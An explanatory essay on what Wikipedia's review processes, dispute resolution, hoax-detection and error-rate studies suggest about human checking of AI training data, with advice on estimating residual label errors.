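# What Wikipedia's disputes show about human checking of AI training data

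## Wikipedia's edit review and the checking of AI training data

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and correct in public. It has more than 300 language editions. Anyone can edit most articles, and the change appears at once. Other volunteers then keep the change, improve it or undo it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, leaves these decisions to the volunteers and rarely acts on articles, doing so only for legal or safety reasons, as Johnson, Liou and colleagues explain in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025).

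A language model learns from very large collections of text and then from smaller sets of examples with answers. A mistake in the examples can become a mistake in the model, so AI developers have people accept, correct or reject data before they train or test a model on it. This is usually called human-in-the-loop verification.

Wikipedia's record suggests that developers could trust a crowd of reviewers to check AI training data, though how far it applies depends on how similar the two kinds of reviewers' work is. Strangers with no common employer have checked one another's claims on Wikipedia since 2001. Their arguments are on public record, and the resulting articles are good enough that developers train their models on them.

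### The rules editors apply

The English Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to show that a reliable source has published a statement, not to prove that the statement is true. Even an editor who is certain of a fact may not add it without such a source. The policy's older wording was "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Whoever adds or restores material must cite a source that states the information explicitly. If the source exists but does not contain the statement, the statement has failed verification, and any other editor may tag or delete it.

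A source is "reliable", roughly, if it has a reputation for checking facts. Academic publications usually rank highest in subjects such as history and medicine. Respected newspapers also count, but most blogs and self-published pages do not. A surprising claim needs several good sources. Editors may not cite Wikipedia itself or a publication that relies on it. Citing such a publication could lead to circular citation, in which a false statement passes from Wikipedia into a publication that editors then cite to support it.

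The neutrality policy (NPOV, for "neutral point of view") covers what editors should do when reliable sources disagree. Johnson and colleagues divide it into tone and due weight. Tone means that editors should not present opinions as facts or facts as opinions, so "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" breaks the rule. Due weight means that each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, so a fringe theory gets little or none in a general article. If the reliable sources on a subject are mostly critical, a neutral article will be mostly critical too, not halfway between the two sides. Editors should describe controversies without trying to resolve them.

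Both policies require an article to be based on its sources, so if the reliable sources agree on something false, an editor who follows every rule will write it into the article.

The third policy, on consensus, covers how editors decide. They weigh the quality of the arguments against the site's other policies. Consensus does not have to be unanimous, and it is not the result of a vote, but a small group on one page cannot overrule the wider community. Most consensus is silent. An edit has presumed consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it, so a sentence that nobody has examined starts with the same formal standing as one that has survived a month of argument. When a discussion ends without agreement, the article usually keeps the wording it had before the proposed change. The main exception is contentious claims about living people, which editors often remove.

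### A sentence in dispute

*I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reproduces part of an October 2010 dispute over the first sentence of the article "Climate change denial". The sentence defined the term as describing "attempts to downplay the extent of global warming", especially for financial or other sectional interests. An editor, DGaw, changed "attempts to downplay" to "those said to be downplaying". A little over four hours later, another editor, Dmcq, contested the edit by reverting it, which restored the earlier wording.

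Wikipedia prohibits editors from repeatedly reverting each other's changes ("edit warring"), so the next step is the talk page, the article's discussion page. DGaw argued there that the old sentence made a claim about deniers' motives, and that it should make clear that the claim comes from people who use the term. Dmcq replied that the phrase "has been associated with" in the next sentence was enough hedging. They disagreed about tone, and neither cited a source in these posts.

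Many disputes never get past the talk page. De Kock and Vlachos collected 7,425 talk-page disputes for which they found no later mediation, and only 201 that went on to mediation. They caution that some editors may not know mediation exists or may not think it worth the trouble, so a dispute may end on the talk page simply because the editors gave up.

Editors who are stuck can ask for outside help, and Wikipedia's dispute resolution page lists the options. When only two editors disagree, a third can give a non-binding opinion. There are noticeboards for questions about sources, neutrality or fringe theories, and one where volunteers mediate. De Kock and Vlachos examined 2,520 archived mediation requests. The volunteers closed 2,134 without accepting them, frequently because the parties had not talked enough first. They accepted the other 386, of which 237 succeeded and 149 failed.

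The most formal way to get outside comment on wording is a request for comment (RfC), which invites the whole community to the talk page and normally runs for 30 days, according to Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard FAQ. At the end, an uninvolved editor, called the closer, may read the discussion and state its outcome in writing.

Arbitration is the last resort. The Arbitration Committee, a panel of experienced editors elected by other editors, can ban people but does not rule on what an article should say. It opened a case about genetically modified organisms (GMOs) on 28 September 2015, after complaints about edit wars and aggressive behaviour, as GamerPro64 reported in *Warning* (2015) for The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. It closed the case on 12 December. The findings in The Signpost's *GMO case decided* (2015) concern who had edit-warred, belittled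 others or added unsourced content. Arbitration changed who could take part and on what terms, but left the wording to the remaining editors. The following month, editors were arguing on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard over whether to write "scientific agreement" or "scientific consensus". In May 2016 the committee declined to order a binding RfC on a dispute in the same topic area, according to Wikipedia's contentious topics page on genetically modified organisms.

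Wikipedia's consensus policy allows editors to reopen a settled question, but they may have to wait. On 4 January 2025 a closer ruled that a disputed sentence in the opening of the article on Zionism met the neutrality policy and should stay. An editor proposed softer wording on 27 January. Others called this disruptive so soon after the ruling, and on 21 February an administrator found consensus for a 12-month ban on discussing the sentence, with 19 editors in favour of a ban of some length and four against. The Jewish Journal, whose coverage is hostile to the sentence, reported these dates and numbers in *Wikipedia Editors Place Moratorium on Controversial Sentence in Zionism Article* (2025). The administrator allowed editors to reopen the matter early if they had two reliable new sources with new information.

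### How people check training data

In *Wikimedia data for AI*, Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) distinguish three stages at which a language model needs data. In pre-training, the model learns from plain text with no questions or answers marked in it. In post-training, it learns from tasks, each with an input and an expected output. In evaluation, developers compare models on benchmarks, which are curated sets of test tasks. Checking item by item belongs mostly to the two later stages, because plain text has no answer for a reviewer to confirm.

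People in the field call this work annotation, and they call a reviewer's answer for an item its label. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation and interviewed ten people who had done annotation work. They sort the tasks into labelling, evaluation and production. In labelling, a reviewer assigns an item to a category, such as the species of a plant in a photo. In evaluation, a reviewer might score an essay against a rubric or choose the better of two AI-written replies; developers use such preferences to steer how a model answers. Production means making new data, such as a caption for a video. Reviewers also check reference answers, such as the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and increasingly they check model-written text that will be used to train another model.

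The reviewers may be crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks through an online platform), annotators trained by the developer, or experts such as lawyers and doctors. A reviewer may also be a model judge, which is a language model that checks or labels data in place of a person.

Suppose five crowd workers name the plant in a photo, and three write "oak" and two write "beech". The team usually keeps "oak" and discards the votes for "beech" without asking those two workers for their reasons. Researchers sometimes call a label chosen this way a silver label. A gold label is one that the team treats as the truth, usually because an expert supplied it, and most teams have gold labels for only part of their data, if they have any. The two workers who wrote "beech" may have been careless, the instructions may have been unclear, or the photo may have been too dark for anyone to tell. If the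 question had been which of two replies is friendlier, the workers may have had different tastes, perhaps because of who they are and where they come from. Harvey and colleagues treat these as separate problems with separate remedies, but the team can't tell from the three-to-two count which of them occurred.

Teams commonly judge the quality of their labels by how often annotators agree. Harvey and colleagues object that agreement is at best evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the labeling would give the same result. It does not show that the labels are valid, meaning correct, because annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

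The table gives the usual case on each side.

| | Wikipedia article | Labelled dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Who may review | Almost anyone | People or models that the developer selects |
| How reviewers reach a result | Open discussion, with reasons | Separate votes, often merged by majority |
| What they cite | Published sources | Usually nothing; they follow written instructions |
| When review ends | It has no fixed end | Usually before training or testing |
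| What record remains | Public history of edits and comments | Often little; many papers do not describe the process |

Both patterns have exceptions. Some annotation teams have another person settle disagreements, and Wikipedia closes some topics to newcomers. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reports that when the Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in early 2025, it also limited editing there to people with at least 500 contributions over at least 30 days.

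### The argument from precedent

"It worked for Wikipedia" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. The argument breaks down into four claims:

1. Review removes most errors. To test this, somebody has to draw a sample of reviewed statements or labels, check them against an independent standard and count the errors that are left.
2. Disputes bring out evidence. If so, statements that editors have fought over should end up with better sources than they had before the fight. A dispute that ends because one side got tired, or got banned, counts against the claim.
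3. Agreement signals truth. This fails wherever reviewers share a mistake. The result is a consensus error, a false statement or label that the review process has accepted.
4. Mistakes get corrected in time. The test is how long errors last, and in particular how many become entrenched errors, which have survived at least one attempt to correct them. "In time" is also a stricter condition for training data. A correction to an article reaches the next reader, whereas a model that has already learned from the old version needs further training or some other fix.

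One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, review could remove nine in ten errors and leave only the ones that everybody believes.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Judging by its subtitle, the closest is a 2024 workshop paper by Kaffee and Johnson, *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination*, which recommends a move "From Trusting Articles to Trusting Edit Processes". The paper addresses a narrower problem. Most language models have probably been trained on Wikipedia, so a test built from its articles may measure what a model has memorized. Kaffee and Johnson suggest building tests from good articles written after the model's training data ends, or from editors' actions, such as their arguments over deleting an article or their handling of contradictory sources. They also discuss involving editors in making benchmarks, as the Wikibench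 project did, but warn against drawing them away from writing the encyclopedia.

None of this means that a crowd's decisions are true, or that labels from paid workers deserve the same trust as Wikipedia's articles. The proposal does partly assume that editors' decisions are correct, because its benchmark would score models against them. A model that correctly disagreed with the editors would lose marks.

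Johnson, Kaffee and Redi document how much the AI field already depends on Wikipedia's review. English Wikipedia made up most of the training text of BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and developers of much larger models have often given it extra weight since. These developers rely on the editors' checking without repeating it. The paper also matches Wikipedia's content policies to developers' goals for their models: neutrality to avoiding bias, verifiability to citing sources, and the ban on original research (editors may not draw conclusions beyond their sources) to reducing made-up claims. It recommends building benchmarks around these policies, which would test whether models meet Wikipedia's standards but not whether reviewers of training data do.

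Johnson, Kaffee and Redi make an exception for deciding which sources are reliable, which all three of those policies depend on. Editors discuss these decisions at length, and the answers change as the sources change. The researchers find it hard to imagine a language model making these judgments, except perhaps by helping to summarise the discussions, and think it undesirable to leave them to AI.

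## How many errors review catches and how many it leaves

The claim that review removes most errors can refer to the catch rate, which is the share of all errors that reviewers found, or to the residual error rate, which is the share of accepted items that are still wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong, and reviewers find and correct 900. The catch rate is 90%, and 1% of the labels are still wrong. If 5,000 labels had been wrong at the start, the same catch rate would have left 5% wrong. A team about to train a model on the data mostly needs to know the residual error rate.

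Reviewers can count the errors they caught but not the ones they missed, because a missed error is recorded the same way as a correct item. To estimate how many they missed, someone has to independently check a random sample of the accepted items. If 20 items in a sample of 1,000 are wrong, the estimated error rate among accepted items is 2%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. In a dataset of 10,000 accepted items, that means about 200 missed errors. If the reviewers had caught 900 errors, they would have caught about 82% of the estimated total of 1,100.

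Nobody seems to have measured the error rate for the whole of Wikipedia against a strong outside standard. Several people have measured parts of it, and their results range from one wrong statement in about 300 to an error in nine out of ten articles. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and what they checked it against.

### The unit and the standard of truth

If an article contains 200 statements and four are false, its error rate is 2% when reviewers count statements, but the whole article counts as wrong when they count articles.

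The nine-in-ten figure comes from Tilman Bayer's *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025) and is the share of articles with at least one error. Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, looked at "featured" articles, the roughly 0.1% that have earned the site's highest quality rating after a review for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style. Every day for a month, Bayer asked GPT-5 to find at least one error in that day's featured article, then checked each alleged error by hand. Bayer confirmed at least one error in 28 of the 31 articles.

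In the same experiment, Bayer confirmed 38 errors, only a little over one per article, and some were as minor as converting 5 miles into 10 kilometres. But a few had lasted for years. A vandal's floor count for a New York skyscraper had stood since 2020, and a mistaken statement that the actor Angela Lansbury took over ownership of the series *Murder, She Wrote* dated from 2008. The 38 are a minimum, because the model listed only a couple of suspected errors per article. The model was also wrong fairly often, as Bayer did not confirm 18 of the 56 errors it listed.

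The number of errors found depends just as much on the standard used. Wikipedia's article on the actor Chris Pratt said that People magazine had placed him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. The sentence meets the verifiability policy because a HuffPost article supports it, but it is probably false, since Bayer concluded that the magazine probably never numbered its list. Bayer recorded the case as inconclusive.

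Some statements can be neither confirmed nor refuted. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked encyclopedia articles written by a language model. They verified 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and found no adequate evidence either way for 30.5%. The error rate is therefore about 1% if the unsettled claims are counted as correct, and about 32% if they are counted as errors. Wikipedia also has many unsettled statements. In September 2025, more than 550,000 English articles contained at least one statement tagged "citation needed", according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026). Somebody had doubted each of these statements, but nobody had yet sourced, reworded or removed it.

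### Experts count the errors

The best-known comparison of Wikipedia with expert judgment is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, which the science journal Nature published in 2005. Nature's news staff sent specialists 50 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica, without telling them which article came from which, and got 42 usable reviews back. The specialists looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. The staff counted 162 of these in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or roughly four and three per article. Only eight errors were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept, with four in each encyclopedia. The pair with the most errors was on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, where a historian of science found 19 in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. One minor error was calling Mendeleev the 14th child in the family instead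 of the 13th.

Britannica demanded a retraction. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), its editors pointed out that 162 is about a third more than 123, which they did not consider close. They also objected to how Nature had produced the numbers:

- Some reviewers saw only excerpts. The one for lipids received a 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, and then listed omissions that the rest of the article covered.
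- Nature's staff added up trivial and fundamental mistakes as if they were equal.
- Many of the "omissions" were editorial choices, such as describing an industrial process in words and leaving out the chemical equation.
- Nobody had checked the reviewers. One of them had "corrected" the spelling of the Italian town Crotone, which Britannica had right.

Nature (2006) refused to retract. Its editors said they had used excerpts from both encyclopedias in a few cases to keep the lengths comparable. They admitted that they had not checked the reviewers' assertions and that some might be wrong. But the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each article came from, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. The editors added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points against it.

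Blinding makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the totals more accurate. If every reviewer had raised one unfounded objection to each article, the true counts would be 120 and 81. Both published totals would be 42 too high, but the gap would still be 39. Nature also didn't count how many statements the articles made, so nobody can convert four errors per article into an error rate. Its figures support the narrower finding that, on 42 science topics in 2005, volunteers came fairly close to a professional encyclopedia. A recent overview of Wikipedia research, *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), calls the exercise informal and adds that quality involves much more than the number of factual errors.

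*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) is a better measurement because its researchers counted statements and used a written standard. They compared Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with the information that pharmacology textbooks had in common. Of the statements they could compare, 99.7% were accurate, and the articles contained 83.8% of the textbook information the researchers looked for. The overlap between textbooks was about 55% for the German books and 74% for the English ones, so the test covered only the settled core of the subject, where mistakes are probably least common.

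But a McGill University article on whether to trust "Dr. Wikipedia" contrasts the 2014 result with a 2023 study of 100 chemotherapy drugs, which rated nearly two-thirds of their Wikipedia articles as poor. Those articles lacked basic information about how to give the drug and when not to. Both results may well be right, because an article whose statements are all true can still leave out a warning that a patient needs, and checking a sample of those statements won't reveal the omission.

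### Statements that contradict each other

Reviewers can find some errors without an outside expert, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true. In Wikipedia's article on the French title Duke of Châtellerault, a table gave 1492 as the year the title was created, while the text gave 1515. The first holder was born in 1492, and somebody had evidently entered his birth year as the year of creation.

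*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, estimates how common such contradictions are. The researchers took a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2024 and used a language model to split text into "atomic facts", short statements that a person can check one at a time. They drew 700 of these at random. For each one, CLAIRE, a program built on a language model, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for passages on the same matter. CLAIRE searches in several rounds, tries to tell apart people and places with the same name, and scores how likely a contradiction is. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of those. The confirmed cases are 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of 1.7 percentage points either way at 99% confidence.

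The researchers call this a lower bound, mainly because a fact counts as consistent if CLAIRE misses the contradiction. CLAIRE does miss some, and on a separate set of difficult cases it classified 69% of the facts correctly. The method also cannot catch an error that appears in only one article, or one that editors have repeated in the same form everywhere, perhaps through circular citation.

The 3.3% figure is a minimum for the share of Wikipedia's statements that contradict another statement, not for the share that are false. When two statements conflict, the sampled one may be true and the mistake may be in another article. Allowing for sampling error, the share of contradictions could be as low as 1.6%.

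The number of contradictions people find also depends on the tools they use. Semnani and colleagues had eight experienced editors each spend half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE, so the count without it would have been well below the number of errors present.

These contradictions have already reached AI datasets. AmbigQA is a set of test questions with answers from Wikipedia, and the researchers found that 4.0% of its examples were contradicted elsewhere in the same copy of the encyclopedia. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers. Of the claims that annotators had labelled as supported, 7.3% were contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, so an annotator who had opened a different article could have labelled them as refuted, though the original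 labels may be faithful to the pages the annotators read.

### How long hoaxes last

The best evidence of how quickly review works comes from hoax articles, which describe made-up people, places or events. Unlike a false sentence in a good article, a hoax clearly begins when someone creates the page and ends when someone deletes it. Experts' counts and contradictions don't measure review's speed.

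Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected all 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that had been checked by an experienced editor after creation, flagged as possible hoaxes, and deleted by agreement among editors. The initial check, called patrol, has existed since November 2007. Patrollers reach 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. They can flag an article during patrol, and any other editor can flag it later.

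The researchers measured the time from patrol to flagging, and the second column of the table shows their results. The last two columns show a calculation of what the shares would be if another 2,000 or 20,000 hoaxes had passed patrol and nobody had ever found them.

| Time after patrol | Share flagged, of the 21,218 found | Share if editors missed another 2,000 | Share if editors missed another 20,000 |
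|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 82% | 46% |
| 1 day | 92% | 84% | 47% |
| 1 week | 94% | 86% | 48% |
| 1 month | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| 1 year | about 99% | 90% | 51% |

Reviewers caught most of the hoaxes within a day. The 8% that survived had a 90% chance of lasting another day, a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. After that, the longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving.

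There are two obvious explanations, with different implications. Clumsy hoaxes may be caught first, leaving the skilful ones. Or hardly anyone may examine an article again once a patroller has passed it. Kumar and colleagues could not separate the two with these data. They did test whether a hoax is caught after a certain number of people have read it, and found that it isn't. Long-lived hoaxes collected more total views than short-lived ones, and 24 hoaxes had over 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them, so most readers don't seem to be checking.

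### Why the hoax figures cannot give the number missed

Every percentage in the table's second column is a share of the hoaxes that somebody eventually found. The 21,218 hoaxes don't include any that are still on the site, and the published 90% would be the same even if there were 20,000 of those. This is selection bias, because a hoax gets into the data only if someone finds it, and the researchers want to measure how well hoaxes are found. They carefully specify hoaxes "that are ever discovered", but that qualification is easy to leave out when repeating the number.

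The figures are also too favourable because they leave out the slow cases from the last year before the researchers collected their data. A hoax from that year could be counted only if editors had caught it in under a year, so even those that editors would catch later are missing.

Some hoaxes had gone undiscovered. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles into hoaxes and non-hoaxes, and ran it over Wikipedia's history. It identified an article on "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, that had been on the site for 6 years and 11 months. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it. Until then, the study would have counted the article as legitimate, which it defined as never flagged by an editor. The classifier was trained on hoaxes that people had already found, so it could also miss unfamiliar kinds of hoax.

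The study also used editors' decisions to determine which articles were hoaxes. Editors had wrongly flagged 960 real articles and cleared them after discussion. If they deleted other real articles by mistake, the study counts those as hoaxes caught, and probably as hoaxes caught quickly.

Later work has not solved this problem. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, could not use the patrol data, which were not public, so they worked from a public list of 190 hoaxes. The list included only hoaxes that had survived for more than a month after patrol or attracted press coverage, so it leans towards successful hoaxes, just as the larger collection leans towards failures. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) contains only proven hoaxes, 311 in total. A single discovery can also abruptly add many hoaxes that earlier counts missed. Elebiary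 and Ciampaglia mention one user who wrote 206 fake entries on Russian medieval history for the Chinese Wikipedia between 2019 and 2022.

Patrol also looks weaker when judged by patrollers' decisions rather than by how soon anyone acted. Among the found hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues sorted by the patroller's decision, patrollers had flagged 12,901 and let 2,692 (17%) through. Other editors presumably caught some of the hoaxes that patrollers let through within the hour.

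### Telling a hoax from a real article

Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment to see what makes a hoax believable. They chose 64 hoaxes that had passed patrol, lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day, and matched them with 64 real articles that had similar length, links and formatting. From these they made 320 pairs of one hoax and one real article. Ten crowd workers judged each pair. They knew that exactly one article was a hoax but could not search the web or follow links.

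The workers were right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier scored 86% on the same pairs, but it also had information that the workers could not see: how long the author had had an account, how many edits the author had made before, whether other articles had mentioned the subject earlier, and how the linked articles connected to one another. When the researchers restricted it to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing, because they had deliberately matched the pairs so that appearance would not help. The workers presumably did better because they could understand what the articles claimed.

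People who saw only the text did badly, and a program with access to the article's background did well, so the result mostly shows how much evidence matters. The 66% figure does not apply to patrollers, who may look things up. It applies much better to an annotator who gets a passage, instructions and a button, which is a common way to check training data. The test was harder than ordinary review in one way, because all the hoaxes had already fooled a patroller, but easier in another, because participants, unlike real reviewers, knew that half the articles were fake.

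The workers tended to mistake short articles with few links for hoaxes, although in these pairs the hoax was usually the longer article. Among the third of hoaxes that fooled people most, the median length was about 2.7 times that of the third that fooled them least. Editors also seem to judge by appearance. Plain text made up 92% of the average hoax caught at patrol, 71% of the average successful hoax and 58% of the average legitimate article; the rest was links, boxes, references and other formatting. Real articles that editors had wrongly flagged were 81% plain text. Good formatting takes effort, so it may once have been a reasonable sign of honest work, but hoaxers and language models can produce it too.

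On some items the crowd did worse than chance. Only 33% of judgments were right for a hoax about a Malaysian television channel, and only 29% for a real article titled "Țițeica". Most reviewers judge such misleading items wrongly, so a majority vote would have got both wrong.

To check the quality of the work, the researchers included test pairs with an obvious answer, in which the real article was about a country, and threw out the labels of anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right. Workers answered 92% of the test pairs correctly, but that figure alone would have made the labels seem far better than they were.

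### The Bicholim conflict

In July 2007 a user added a 4,500-word article to Wikipedia about an invented war between colonial Portugal and India's Maratha Empire in 1640 and 1641. The article said the war ended in a peace treaty that helped make Goa an independent state. Kevin Morris reported the hoax for The Daily Dot in *After a half-decade, massive Wikipedia hoax finally exposed* (2013).

The article probably falls outside the 21,218, because patrol did not yet exist when it appeared. But editors gave it a more demanding review and rated it a "good article", one step below "featured" in prestige, and it kept that status for about five years. Its probable author also nominated it for featured status. According to HuffPost's *Wikipedia Hoax 'Bicholim Conflict' Deleted From Site*, editors turned it down because it leaned too heavily on "a few weak sources". They had judged the list of sources,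 but apparently nobody had tried to find any of the books.

In December 2012 an editor called ShelfSkewed tried to find the books the article cited. None appeared to exist, and on 29 December ShelfSkewed proposed deleting the article. UPI (2013) reported that ShelfSkewed had chosen the article arbitrarily. No reader had complained, and nothing in the article had changed.

The verifiability policy was enough to stop this hoax on the first day, but the reviewers checked only that the article appeared to have sources. Their approval may have made the problem worse, because a quality rating gives later editors a reason to check other articles instead. A "verified" column in a dataset carries the same risk if it doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the source or only saw that one was cited.

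### What a data team should record

Most teams keep a count of the errors they fix. On its own, that count cannot tell good data from lazy review, because it falls both when there are fewer errors and when people stop looking. To estimate what is left, a team needs some further records:

- The unit (a label, a statement or a whole document), the standard the reviewer applied, and how serious each error was.
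- What the reviewer actually opened or searched for before accepting the item.
- "Could not tell" as an answer of its own, so that unsettled items do not disappear among the correct ones.
- The date when each item was accepted, the date of any later correction, and what led to the correction: routine review, a random check, a complaint or a fault in the trained model.
- Results on planted test items, kept apart from results on ordinary items, with a note of how hard the planted ones were.
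- A sample of rejected items that a second person has checked, since review can also throw out good data.

The team needs to keep drawing random samples from the accepted items, including old ones, and give the checker more evidence than the first reviewer had. It should record the size of each sample as well as the errors in it. Even if a checker finds no errors in 300 random items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 10,000 wrong labels in a dataset of a million.

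## How a contested edit is settled

Random checks find errors that nobody has disputed. When editors openly disagree about a sentence, they settle the harder cases through a request for comment (RfC) and a written ruling by a closer. The second claim in the argument from precedent is that disputes bring out evidence. Whether they do depends a good deal on how closers work and how often they turn up.

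### What a closer does

Experienced editors describe the job in Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, an essay that carries no official authority. The steps are roughly these:

1. Decide whether to take the case. Ideally, the closer doesn't care how it ends. An editor who badly wants to close one particular RfC probably shouldn't. For extremely contentious cases, a panel of typically three administrators does the job.
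2. Read everything, including the policies that editors cite, the earlier discussions they link to, and any changes somebody made to the question after people had begun answering it.
3. Discount the weak comments. The closer ignores arguments that misread policy or have no basis in it. Sockpuppets (extra accounts run by one person) and people recruited to support one side get little or no weight. A comment that only says "per previous editor" counts after the more substantial ones, and "strong support" counts no more than "support".
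4. Weigh what is left. An argument from the core of the neutrality policy outweighs one about style. In disputes over content, the number and quality of the sources matter a lot. It can also matter whether one side has answered the other's points.
5. Write the ruling. It usually finds consensus for the proposal, consensus against it or no consensus, and it should explain to the losing side why its arguments lost.

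The closer may not base the ruling on their own opinion. Editors call such a ruling a "supervote". For the same reason, a closer shouldn't normally rely on an argument that no participant made, or impose a compromise that nobody proposed.

An editor who objects to a ruling is expected to talk to the closer first, since the closer can amend or withdraw it. After that, the editor can appeal to the administrators' noticeboard. Reviewers there generally ask whether the ruling was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. Repeating an argument from the discussion, or raising a new one, is not a valid objection.

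A made-up case shows how this differs from a majority vote. Twelve editors discuss whether an article should call a product unsafe. Eight say yes, but five of them write only "per above", and the other three rely on one newspaper story. The four opponents show that the newspaper has retracted the story. A majority vote would put "unsafe" in the article by two to one. A closer who followed the essay would leave the word out, because "no numbers can make up for an invalid argument".

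The number of editors on each side still matters, most of all where a policy needs interpreting, because it shows which reading the community prefers. The essay gives a very rough guideline that "no consensus" results usually fall between 30% and 70% support.

### How often closers overrule the majority

The best numbers come from deletion debates, where editors vote to keep or delete an article and give reasons, and an administrator then decides. Mayfield and Black (2019) analysed 369,592 of these debates from English Wikipedia in *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model*. When the vote wasn't tied, administrators sided with the majority 94.8% of the time. They almost never overruled a lead of two or more votes for deletion, or of four or more for keeping.

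In a companion paper, *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment* (2019), the same researchers gave a program only the vote counts, and it predicted 93.5% of the final outcomes. Always guessing "delete" would have been right 74% of the time.

So a ruling nearly always matches the vote count, at least in this kind of debate. Administrators may count votes and then find reasons, or the majority may usually have the better case because most participants know the policies and have read the earlier arguments. These figures fit both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would need to pick out debates in which the majority clearly argued worse, without looking at the outcome, and then check how administrators closed them.

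Practice also varies between language editions. *Who Decides What Stays and Why* (Gao and Ji, 2026) examined 5,920 deletion debates on Chinese Wikipedia that had at least two identifiable votes. Closers went against the majority in 4.2% to 13.3% of these debates, depending on the year.

### Disputes that nobody closes

Many requests for comment (RfCs) never get a ruling. For a study published in 2018, Jane Im, Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger collected 7,316 RfCs that editors had opened on English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017. Zhang's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, gives the details.

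The researchers could determine the outcome of 7,087 RfCs. Closers formally closed 57.7% of them. In another 9.5%, someone deliberately ended the RfC without a formal ruling, for example because everyone agreed. The remaining 32.9% went stale, meaning discussion stopped, nobody closed the RfC, and a program eventually removed the RfC notice.

Saying that a third of RfCs go unresolved probably overstates the problem a little. The researchers read 40 RfCs that had never been formally closed, and in four of them the participants had more or less agreed. The program had removed the notice from two of those four, so they would be stale in the main count. But even successful RfCs were slow. Those with a formal ruling took 46 days on average, including 17 days of waiting for a closer after the discussion had ended.

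To find out why RfCs stall, the researchers also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. Some of the problems begin with how an RfC is opened. Of the 40 RfCs the researchers read, 22 contained comments about the RfC itself, and 14 of those had a problem caused by the person who opened it, such as vague or biased wording. Long arguments between a few participants also discourage both newcomers and closers.

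The closers also avoided some cases. Six of the ten mentioned discussions too complicated to make sense of, and six mentioned not knowing enough about the subject. One admitted skipping an RfC because "this doesn't matter". The hardest cases they took on required several hours of unpaid work, sometimes spread over days. Another closer settled a dispute between two large factions and later found people citing it as a reason to oppose the closer's request for a new role on the site.

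The team then trained a program to predict which RfCs would go stale, using 61 features of the discussion, the participants and the page. It was right 75.3% of the time, only about 8 points better than the 67.2% achieved by always guessing that an RfC will be closed. Im (2018) reports in *rfc.sql*, the public release of the data, that the program came close to its full accuracy within a week of an RfC's opening. The published precision and recall imply that it recognised about 53% of the RfCs that went stale and wrongly flagged about 14% of those that didn't. It could help volunteers decide where to look first, but it would miss nearly half the stalled cases.

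RfCs with more comments and deeper reply chains were somewhat less likely to be closed, and those with experienced participants were somewhat more likely. The correlations are weak, but they are consistent with the interviews. If closers tend to pass over the messiest disputes, the settled ones are easier on average than the full set. A data team skews its data in the same way if it drops every item its reviewers couldn't agree on. The remaining labels will make the task look more clear-cut than it is, and a model tested on them will look better than it should.

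### Do later votes add anything?

Editors in a public discussion can read the earlier votes before adding their own. If they copy those votes, which researchers call herding, ten votes may contain little more information than the first two.

*Beyond Notability* (Taraborelli and Ciampaglia, 2010) reported herding in deletion debates. When one kind of vote was unusually common early in a debate, it tended to be unusually common towards the end. Mayfield and Black found a similar pattern in their larger collection. Administrators kept an article in 20.7% of all debates, but in 62.2% of those where the first vote was to keep it. When the first vote was to delete, they deleted the article 84.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% overall.

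Mayfield and Black point out that this pattern would appear even if nobody copied anybody, because an article that deserves to stay will attract "keep" votes throughout the debate. Early votes also don't seem to settle the result. When the researchers had their program forecast the result after each contribution, using the votes so far, it was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% when it had the whole debate.

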